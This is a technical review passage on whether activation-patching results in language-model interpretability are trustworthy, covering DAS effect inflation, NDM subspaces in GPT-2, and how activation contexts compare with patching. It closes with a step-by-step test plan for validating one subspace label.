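DAS normally trains with cross-entropy, a loss that keeps falling as the wanted answer becomes more probable. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained it this way on 1,168 combinations of task and model, using fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. At the last state before the output, replacing the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole input. DAS exceeded this effect in 1,103 combinations, and the median for each model was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the whole-state effect. They then retrained from the same random starting directions using squared error, with the whole-state effect as its target. The effects of the learned directions differed from that target by a median of 3.0%, so most of the excess came from the objective.

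Earlier in the network, they compared DAS with whole-state patching at 18,221 places in six small models, where a place is one region of the sentence at one layer. DAS had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them. At 4,300 places, DAS changed the output although whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, even in combination with another region. Most of these DAS effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the whole input. Keeping all later attention weights fixed removed 75% of their combined size, so many of the learned directions seem to work by changing where the model attends.

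On the CausalGym benchmark, DAS scores a median of two to three times as high as whole-state patching. When Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the comparison in six models, DAS's excess over whole-state patching at the same places accounted for the entire gap. Given the results above, the higher score is not evidence that DAS locates variables more precisely.

If patching a direction has a larger effect than patching the whole state, that doesn't show the direction is wrong. This was true of the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues validated (140.7% against 123.6%), which passed several tests that don't depend on the size of its effect.

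#### A check in three steps

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting three things with every learned effect:

1. Patch the whole state at the same place, both alone and together with one other region of the same layer, and use the larger effect as the reference.
2. Divide the learned effect by this reference. If the ratio is reliably above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that training chose.
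3. If the reference is not reliably above zero, don't treat the learned effect as evidence that the model uses this place.

They also recommend repeating the learned patch with the attention weights fixed. These are some of their results for a movie review in Qwen2.5-0.5B, as multiples of the effect of replacing the whole input:

| Place | DAS | Whole state | DAS, attention fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
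| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.048 | about 0 | 0.006 |
| Last state before the output | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 |

Attention carries almost all of the excess at "cherished" and none of it at the last state. The ratio below 1 at "sweet" isn't evidence against the direction, because the reference may include an effect that appears only together with another region.

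### What the sum rule implies for NDM

NDM never trains on the model's output, so its training does not favour dormant paths. The patching scores that helped to choose its settings depend on how concentrated the effects are, not how large. An inflated effect is therefore less likely than with DAS, but still possible. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that patching an untrained direction can also have a larger effect than patching the whole state if the direction happens to lie between the change in the state and the gradient.

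The sum rule applies because NDM's subspaces are orthogonal and together make up the whole stream. Huang and Hahn patched the whole state in Qwen and Gemma, but their figures for the five GPT-2 tests are for single subspaces, which allow only a rough check. In the start-year test, all 13 subspaces have a positive average effect. These effects add up to 45.0 percentage points, and the largest is 29.7, so patching the whole state should have a larger effect than patching any one subspace. The sum only approximates the whole-state effect, since probabilities can't rise above 1 or fall below 0.

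The Gini coefficient gives similar information for the other four tests. If all the subspaces except the largest together had a negative effect, the coefficient would exceed $(S-1)/S$, where $S$ is the number of subspaces. That limit is 0.91 or 0.92 in these tests, and NDM's coefficients range from 0.50 to 0.89. In every test, the remaining subspaces together must therefore either push the output in the same direction as the largest one or have no net effect. To first order, the largest subspace's effect does not exceed that of the whole state, whereas the MLP direction's effect clearly exceeded that of its MLP.

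In the previous-token test, the largest effect is 3.60, and no other subspace has an effect above 0.03. The effects of the other ten subspaces sum to at least zero, so none can be below about −0.27. To cancel the largest effect, a single subspace would need a negative effect about 13 times that size. Patching the whole state on the same 1,000 prompts would be a better test, because it would replace this first-order estimate with a measurement.

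#### The two defences

Huang and Hahn give two main reasons why the illusion should not affect their tests, and also cite the recovered contexts as validation. The first is that NDM searches for subspaces with little mutual information, whereas the illusion needs subspaces that depend on each other. The opening example fits this, since the value along one diagonal determines the value along the other, while the second coordinate never varies and so shares no information with the first. NDM's objective also favours the original axes in this example. If neighbouring activations are a distance $\delta$ apart along the first coordinate, the neighbour distances sum to $\delta$ for the axes and $\sqrt2\,\delta$ for the diagonals.

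In GPT-2, however, training reduces the mutual information without bringing it to zero, and the rule for merging subspaces allows quite a lot to remain. The best run merged two subspaces only if their mutual information exceeded 0.04 per dimension, counting the dimensions of both, so two 32-dimensional subspaces could share up to 2.56 without being merged. A property with two values, such as which name comes first, carries at most one bit, so both subspaces could encode it completely. The rotation may still separate them, but the merging rule doesn't guarantee that.

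NDM estimates mutual information on web text, while the tests use IOI and Greater-than prompts. IOI prompts vary in only a few ways, so two subspaces that are nearly independent in web text may change together in these prompts. Measuring the mutual information again on the test prompts would show whether this happens.

The second reason is that the tests patch the residual stream, as Makelov and colleagues recommend. At a given token, everything that earlier layers contribute passes through the stream, so the information can't bypass the patch as it can when an MLP is patched. Makelov and colleagues also found that every direction in the stream after layer 8 is read by at least one later attention head. A direction can still be irrelevant to a task if the heads that read it don't contribute to that task.

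Tanyel and Ayvaz's results weaken this defence considerably, because all the inflated effects they measured inside the network come from the residual stream. Patching there prevents one form of the illusion, but a trained direction can still have a larger effect than patching the whole state. The better argument for NDM is that its subspaces were not trained to produce large effects, and that the published scores show no sign of one subspace cancelling another.

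### Patched states that the model never produces

In the opening example, the patched state (0, 1) does not occur on either input. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* proves that patching will eventually produce such states in most cases. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from $(r,0)$ and the second from $(0,r)$ gives $(r,r)$, which is $r\sqrt2$ from the centre and so outside the disc. The only exception is a box aligned with the patched axes, where each coordinate can vary independently of the others. Fully independent subspaces would come close to this exception, which is another reason to want low mutual information.

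The same paper tested three common methods: patching along the average difference between two classes, replacing activations with their reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder, and a variant of DAS. All three produced states that differed more from natural states than natural states differed among themselves. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but if the altered state activates a path that ordinary inputs never use, the patch may give the expected answer for the wrong reason or change behaviour that nobody measures. As a partial remedy, the paper adds a training term that keeps patched states close to natural ones, which reduced the divergence in a model with 7 billion parameters without lowering accuracy.

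Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, show that measuring how far a patched state is from its nearest natural neighbour doesn't guard against misleading patching effects. They added hidden pathways to GPT-2 Small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. These pathways are inactive on every benchmark prompt but can become active when a patch creates an unusual state. Liu and Chen switched the pathways off to find which of 1.4 million interventions had relied on them.

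Each detection method's score was how often it ranked a success through a hidden pathway above a genuine one, so guessing would score 0.5. On a task about pronouns, nearest-neighbour distance scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so successes through hidden pathways were, if anything, closer to natural states than genuine ones. The best score on any task was 0.62.

In a test that worked better, Liu and Chen reran each patched model while limiting every later MLP neuron to its range on ordinary inputs with the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference disappeared. The test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when a pathway pushed individual neurons out of their usual range. On the three larger models, it scored 0.39 to 0.70 when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination of activations was unusual.

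When Liu and Chen applied this test to the unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on out-of-range activity. This is reassuring for NDM's tests on GPT-2 Small, although it is little evidence about unusual combinations. On Qwen2.5-7B, however, DAS still sometimes succeeded on subject-verb agreement when they barred it from both the genuine direction and the directions with the most variance, and about 30% of these successes relied on out-of-range activity. Huang and Hahn worked with the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B and replaced a subspace at every token at once, which may well create stranger states than a patch at a single token. Liu and Chen's test would show whether this affects Huang and Hahn's results.

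### Alignment maps without limits

A patch can also succeed because the method that decides what to patch is too flexible. To test whether a model follows some algorithm, researchers use an alignment map, a function that translates the model's state into the algorithm's variables. They swap the value of one variable and translate the result back into a model state. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) argues that if the map can be any function, a match between the model and the algorithm is not evidence that the model follows it. Its non-linear maps reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy on randomly initialised models, which had learned nothing about the task.

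Requiring the map to be linear avoids the problem, but a linear map may miss information that a model encodes non-linearly. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* also found that simpler maps were enough for perfect accuracy as a model's training progressed. It may therefore be useful to report how complex a map has to be, along with its accuracy.

NDM avoids this problem because its map is a rotation. But using a linear map doesn't prevent inflated effects, since patching even a single direction can inflate an effect.

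### Effects that backup components hide

The opposite error is to dismiss a subspace that the model does use. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that disabling one attention layer caused another to increase its effect and partly make up for the loss. Wang and colleagues had seen similar behaviour in the IOI circuit, where backup heads take over when the heads that normally copy the answer are disabled.

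*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures self-repair as the difference between a head's direct contribution and the actual fall in the logit difference when the head's output is replaced. Suppose a head contributes 0.5 logits to the right answer, and replacing its output with one from an unrelated text removes nearly all of that contribution. If the logit difference falls by only 0.2, later components have made up about 0.3. Looking only at the fall would underestimate the head's contribution by more than half.

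Backup behaviour is probably a smaller problem for NDM's tests. The patch inserts a normal value from a very similar prompt, so later heads still receive a usable signal and are less likely to compensate.

Redundancy is a more likely cause of missed effects. If two subspaces hold the same property and later layers need only one of them, patching either one alone changes little. Five of the subspaces after layer 4 encode recent tokens, so patching them one at a time could easily understate their combined effect. If so, the individual effects would add up to less than the effect of patching the whole state, and patching pairs of subspaces would show which ones can substitute for each other.

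## Where contexts and patching results agree and where they part

A correct interpretation of a subspace should predict both which texts have similar subspace activations and how patching the subspace changes the output. Šekrst and Geld point out that the same description can pass a test that identifies the activation and fail one that intervenes on it, because the two tests measure different things. A survey, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), counts predicting the effect on the output as the most rigorous test of a description.

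For GPT-2 Small, Huang and Hahn report both kinds of evidence on a number of subspaces. Effects are in logits, or in percentage points of probability for the start-year test after layer 9:

| | Largest effect in a patching test | Small effect in the test at that layer |
|---|---|---|
| Clear contexts | Layer 4, subspace 6 (previous token): 3.60. Layer 6, subspace 4 (copied token): size not reported. Layer 9, subspace 4 (copied token): 29.7 points | Layer 4, subspaces 2, 7 and 8 (current token, position, topic): at most 0.03. Layer 9, subspaces 5, 6 and 7 (topic, syntactic role, position): at most 0.6 points |
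| Unclear contexts | Layer 8, subspace 9: 2.31 | Layer 4, subspaces 9 and 10: at most 0.03. Layer 9, subspaces 9 to 12: 0.7 to 1.2 points |

The table leaves out most of the local-context subspaces, whose contexts are readable but hard to tell apart. We also can't calculate a rate of agreement from it, because Huang and Hahn read every subspace after layers 4 and 9 but describe only the ones with the largest effect in a position test after layers 6 and 8. They describe no contexts for the name test after layer 8, where the effect was least concentrated. Those contexts might show whether several subspaces each hold part of the name.

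After layer 9, the four subspaces without a reading account for 3.4 of the 45.0 points in the start-year test, or about 8%, although they hold 43% of the variance. The readings therefore cover most of what matters for this task, but may not for others.

### The previous token

The contexts and the patching result agree best on subspace 6 after layer 4. Both suggest that it encodes the previous token, even though the contexts came from a passage about licences and the patching result from sentences about Mary and John.

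Each kind of evidence also shows something the other misses. The contexts show that the subspace also holds words like "under" and "a", which the patching test couldn't show because it only exchanged one name for another. Several subspaces after layer 4 hold the last one or two tokens, and reading their contexts can't show which of them the induction heads depend on. Patching shows that it is subspace 6, whose effect is more than 100 times that of any other.

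At the token "under", the contexts reflected two earlier words, "copyrighted" and "work". We can't tell from the patching test whether later heads also use the word two places back, because that word stayed the same at both patched tokens ("When" before "Mary and", and "and" before "John went"). Patching in a value from a text in which only that word differs would settle this. If the output changed, "previous token" would be too narrow a label.

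### Copied tokens behind the year and the position

For subspace 4 after layer 9, patching suggests that the subspace holds the start year, while the contexts in ordinary text suggest that it holds copied tokens of many kinds. Both can be right. In the Greater-than prompt "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 splits the first year into "17" and "32". The prompt ends on a second "17", so induction finds the first "17" and copies the "32" that followed it. The start year is then one of many copied tokens the subspace can hold, and the later MLPs turn it into a preference for higher numbers.

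If the wider reading is right, patching the subspace from a text where the model has copied "ant" into one where it has copied "10" should make "ant" more likely. The start-year test can't check this. If the patch had no effect, the subspace would still encode copied tokens in general, but our evidence that the model uses them would be limited to years.

The subspace probably doesn't hold all the year information either. Huang and Hahn also tried a version of NDM that splits large subspaces instead of merging small ones. Its best subspace for the start year had an effect of 40.7 points and 162 dimensions, compared with 64 dimensions here.

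Something similar may be happening after layer 6. The test there, which swaps the order of the names, suggests that subspace 4 holds the position of the repeated name. The contexts that Huang and Hahn show for this subspace share the token that induction has copied. In IOI prompts, that token identifies the position. The word after the first "John" is "and" if he is the first person named, and a verb such as "went" if he is the second. At the second "John", induction copies that word, which Huang and Hahn treat as equivalent to his position.

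Patching from ordinary text can test whether the subspace holds the copied token or a position. One would take the subspace's value from a passage where the model has copied "and" after a repeated word that isn't a name, and patch it in at the second "John". If the subspace holds the copied token, the model should behave much as it does after the position swap, but there is no reason to expect this if it holds a position.

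### A large effect without a reading

Patching subspace 9 after layer 8 cuts the odds of the right name by a factor of about ten, while the next largest effect in the same test is a factor of about two (0.78 logits). But nearly all activations in the subspace point in the same direction, so a nearest-neighbour search by cosine similarity returns almost any text. The subspace could be labelled "position of the repeated name", but that label would come from the researchers' choice of counterfactual input, and another pair of prompts might have led to a different one.

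One could first compare the lengths of the subspace's activations for the two name orders. If they are short for one order and long for the other, the subspace encodes the order in activation length, and one could sort ordinary texts by activation length to see what changes it. If the lengths are the same, the signal must lie in small differences of angle.

It may also be better to describe such a subspace by its effects. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes sparse-autoencoder features by both what activates them and how they affect the output. It found that in middle layers, neither the texts that activate a feature nor the vocabulary tokens closest to it reliably describe its effect on the output. Its method therefore intervenes on a feature in texts where the feature is already active and records how the output changes. On 100 features from five layers, this method scored higher at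 every layer than a comparison method called Token Change.

Huang and Hahn suggest that subspace 9 carries a signal not to attend to part of the text. One could test this by patching the subspace in ordinary text and recording where later heads attend. If the suggestion is right, those heads should attend less to some earlier part of the text. If the output changes but attention does not, it is wrong.

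### Clear contexts with little effect

The model may use a subspace with clear contexts even if patching it does little. After layer 4, subspaces 2, 7 and 8 encode the current token, the position and the topic, and patching any of them changes the logit difference by at most 0.03. However, all three properties are the same in both prompts at the patched tokens, so patching should hardly change these subspaces' activations. The output would then stay the same even if every later layer depended on them.

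A small effect is informative only if the patch changed the activation. One can check this with a ratio:

$$m_s=\frac{\bigl\lVert \hat h^{(s)}_{\text{crp}}-\hat h^{(s)}_{\text{cln}}\bigr\rVert}{\text{average distance between two random activations in subspace } s}$$

If $m_s$ is close to 0, the patch barely changed the activation, so it tested almost nothing. If it is close to 1, the activation changed about as much as it would between unrelated tokens, and a small effect is evidence that this output doesn't depend on the subspace at this place. The ratio is a rough guide, because later layers may respond strongly to a small change. The local-context subspaces after layer 4 are a good place to try this ratio. Some of them probably depend on the previous token, which changed, so their small effects may be more informative.

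A small model that counts letters shows most clearly that the choice of counterfactual matters. Huang and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer on strings such as "vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:8", where the last number is how many times the letter after the bar appears before the bar. From the preimages, they concluded that the first layer's head collects the count at the letter after the bar and the second layer's head moves it to the colon.

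To test this, they changed one letter before the bar and patched head outputs one after another, leaving the earlier patches in place. They credited each output with the further change it caused in the logit difference. Once they had patched either of the two heads in the proposed path, patching the other had almost no further effect, as expected if the count travels from one head to the other.

They then repeated the experiment with a random string as the counterfactual input, and this time the position embeddings, which encode each token's position, also had a clear effect. Longer strings tend to contain more of every letter, and the model uses this as a rough hint. The first experiment couldn't have revealed this effect because changing one letter doesn't change the length. The preimages did show that the activation at the colon encodes approximate length, so in this case contexts revealed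 information that the model used but the first patching test missed.

*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) found that the most selective sparse-autoencoder features, those most closely tied to a task variable, were not the ones with the largest causal effect. It calls some features "selective but inert" and says they carry information in a form that the network doesn't use. That may be true in some cases, but a feature could also have no effect because the same information exists elsewhere or because the task doesn't need it. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) stresses that patching results also depend on the prompts, the contrast between them, the size of the patched part and the measure of behaviour.

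To argue that the model doesn't use a subspace at all, one would have to replace the activations in that subspace with values from random tokens, across many kinds of text, and find that predictions hardly get worse. Even then, another subspace might be compensating. For the position subspace, the best texts to start with would be ones where position clearly matters.

It also helps to score the two properties separately. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) gives each feature an input score, the share of its top activating tokens that are also among the vocabulary tokens closest to its direction, and an output score, which measures the feature's relationship with the model's output. A subspace could have two similar scores, and a low output score wouldn't make its contexts wrong.

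### InversionView and the IOI circuit

In the largest comparison of readings with an existing circuit, also from 2024, Huang and colleagues applied InversionView to the outputs of the 26 attention heads that Wang and colleagues had identified in the IOI circuit. They count 23 heads as consistent with the earlier account and three as differing from it.

Contexts and patching agree, for example, on the heads that steer the model away from the repeated name. Wang and colleagues patched in outputs from specially built prompts and concluded that these heads send two signals, the name itself and its position. InversionView found both signals without such prompts, and also showed that two of the four heads encode only the position while the other two encode the name as well.

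The three differences are less of a conflict than they seem:

| Head | Earlier account | InversionView | Evidence for the earlier account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0, heads 1 and 10 | position of the first mention | the name | where the heads attend |
| Layer 5, head 9 | affects the answer through the heads that tell the model to avoid the repeated name | almost nothing | patching |

Wang and colleagues knew that the two heads in layer 0 attend from the second mention of a name to the first, but had only guessed what the heads copy. The contexts therefore contradict only that guess, and patching the name and the position separately could show which account is right. Contexts and patching results really disagree only for the head in layer 5. The decoder was trained only on IOI prompts, which may have hidden what this head detects.

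The count of 23 is somewhat generous, because Huang and colleagues knew the published account when they read the preimages, and for several heads the reading holds only "most of the time". Still, a head's output occupies only a 64-dimensional part of the stream, much like one of NDM's subspaces, so the result is relevant to those subspaces too.

### Readings that predicted patching effects and errors

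The evidence is stronger for the small model that adds three-digit numbers, because Huang and colleagues could test a complete set of readings. When the model predicted the first digit of the answer, three heads in the first layer appeared to bring the hundreds digits to the equals sign, and the fourth appeared to bring the tens digits, which determine the carry.

They then patched in head outputs from sums whose digits differed in one place. The fourth head had no effect when the hundreds digits changed, but it was the important one when the tens digits changed. They did the same for the other digits of the answer. Across all of these experiments, no activation left out of their account contributed more than 5.92% of the total. The readings therefore predicted both where an effect would appear and where it wouldn't.

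They also explained the model's mistakes. The ones digits affect the hundreds place only in sums like 250 + 349, where the tens digits add up to 9 and one more in the ones place would turn 599 into 600. Huang and colleagues found no reliable path from the ones digits to the first digit of the answer, and every error in that digit occurred in a sum of this kind. The model still got about 80% of these sums right, compared with 50% for guessing, so it must get some information about the ones digits, and two heads did occasionally encode them vaguely.

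This is about as close as contexts and patching have come to fully confirming each other. But the model had only 32 dimensions and a task with known rules, and nobody has produced a comparable account of a whole layer of GPT-2.

### How independent the two kinds of evidence are

Huang and Hahn use the patching scores to argue that NDM's subspaces are meaningful, and cite the contexts as one reason to trust the patching. This isn't circular in itself, because two imperfect methods can corroborate each other if they don't share the same errors. Here, though, their errors overlap in several ways.

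Half of the texts in the search pool are IOI or Greater-than prompts, which Huang and Hahn made the same way as the prompts for the patching tests. These prompts are short, so they probably supply only 2% or 3% of the activations, but they could easily supply most of the neighbours for a query about a name or a year. In subspace 0 after layer 4, the contexts for "John" all come from texts that contain more than one name. Every IOI prompt does too, so this interpretation of the subspace may partly reflect what is in the pool.

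The people who read the contexts also knew the patching results. Huang and Hahn introduce the contexts for subspace 4 after layer 6 by saying that this subspace has the highest effect in its test, "so it should encode output of induction heads". They reason the same way about the start year after layer 9.

A match between the contexts and the patching result is weaker evidence when the person reading the contexts already knows that result. Suppose a reader names the right property 90% of the time when the contexts show it. If a reader who doesn't know the patching result would name the same property 10% of the time when the contexts don't show it, a match multiplies the odds that the reading is right by nine. A reader who knows the result might name that property 60% of the time even if the contexts showed nothing, in which case a match multiplies the odds by only 1.5.

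The circuit behind the patching tests is not entirely separate either. Huang and Hahn use it to decide which layers and tokens to patch, and they cite InversionView as a second confirmation of it. This is a minor problem, because Wang and colleagues had already found evidence for the circuit through interventions. As described earlier, the patching scores were also used to help choose the partition.

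Finally, both methods use the same subspaces, so if one subspace mixes two variables, the contexts may reflect the one with the larger activations while the patching effect comes from the other. The label and the effect would then seem to agree by accident. One way to check is to patch in several hundred activations at different distances from the original and plot the effect against distance. If both methods reflect the same variable, nearby activations should change the output little and distant ones should change it more.

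The previous-token result is least affected by these problems, because no IOI prompt could have produced contexts about "under". The reading of subspace 4 after layer 9 is also fairly robust, because Huang and Hahn found copied words as well as start years, and expectation alone would have led them only to start years.

### A test plan for one subspace

The plan below uses subspace 6 after layer 4 and the label "previous token" as its example. Someone reads the contexts before the patching is run, so that they can't know its result. Researchers should decide in advance what counts as passing each step.

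1. **Train a second partition.** For GPT-2 Small this takes about two hours per layer on one H100 GPU. Retrieve contexts for the same tokens under both partitions. If the second has no previous-token subspace, reject the claim that the subspace is a unit of the model. Readings of individual activations may still be right.

2. **Read the contexts blind.** Remove all task prompts from the pool, and mix the contexts with sets from random subspaces of the same size. Give them to two people who don't know the patching results. If they can't agree on a label, reject the reading. If random subspaces produce the same label just as often, the contexts are no evidence for this partition.

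3. **Score the label on held-out contexts**, including a different kind of text such as source code. Reject it if it predicts which passages belong to the preimage no better than a label written for another token.

4. **Write minimal pairs.** Reject the label if the activation stays in the preimage when only the previous token changes, or leaves it when the previous token stays the same and everything else changes.

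5. **Patch in a different previous token.** Use a task that played no part in choosing the partition, and run each pair of inputs in both directions, as Tanyel and Ayvaz do. First confirm that patching the whole state changes the output and that the subspace activation itself changes, since otherwise the test is uninformative. If both conditions hold but patching the subspace has no effect, either alone or on top of a patch to another subspace with recent tokens, reject the claim that the model uses it for this task.

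6. **Patch in the same previous token from an unrelated text.** Let someone who doubts the label choose the texts. Reject the label if the output shifts nearly as much as it does with a value from a random token.

7. **Look for a misleading effect.** Compare the effect with that of the whole state, repeat the patch with attention fixed, and keep later neurons within their ordinary range. If the effect depends on activity that ordinary inputs never produce, reject it as evidence of function, even if the contexts were clear.

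8. **Repeat steps 5 and 6 on a second task and on ordinary text.** If the predicted effects appear only in the first task, reject "previous token" as a description of what the subspace does in general, and limit the claim to that task.
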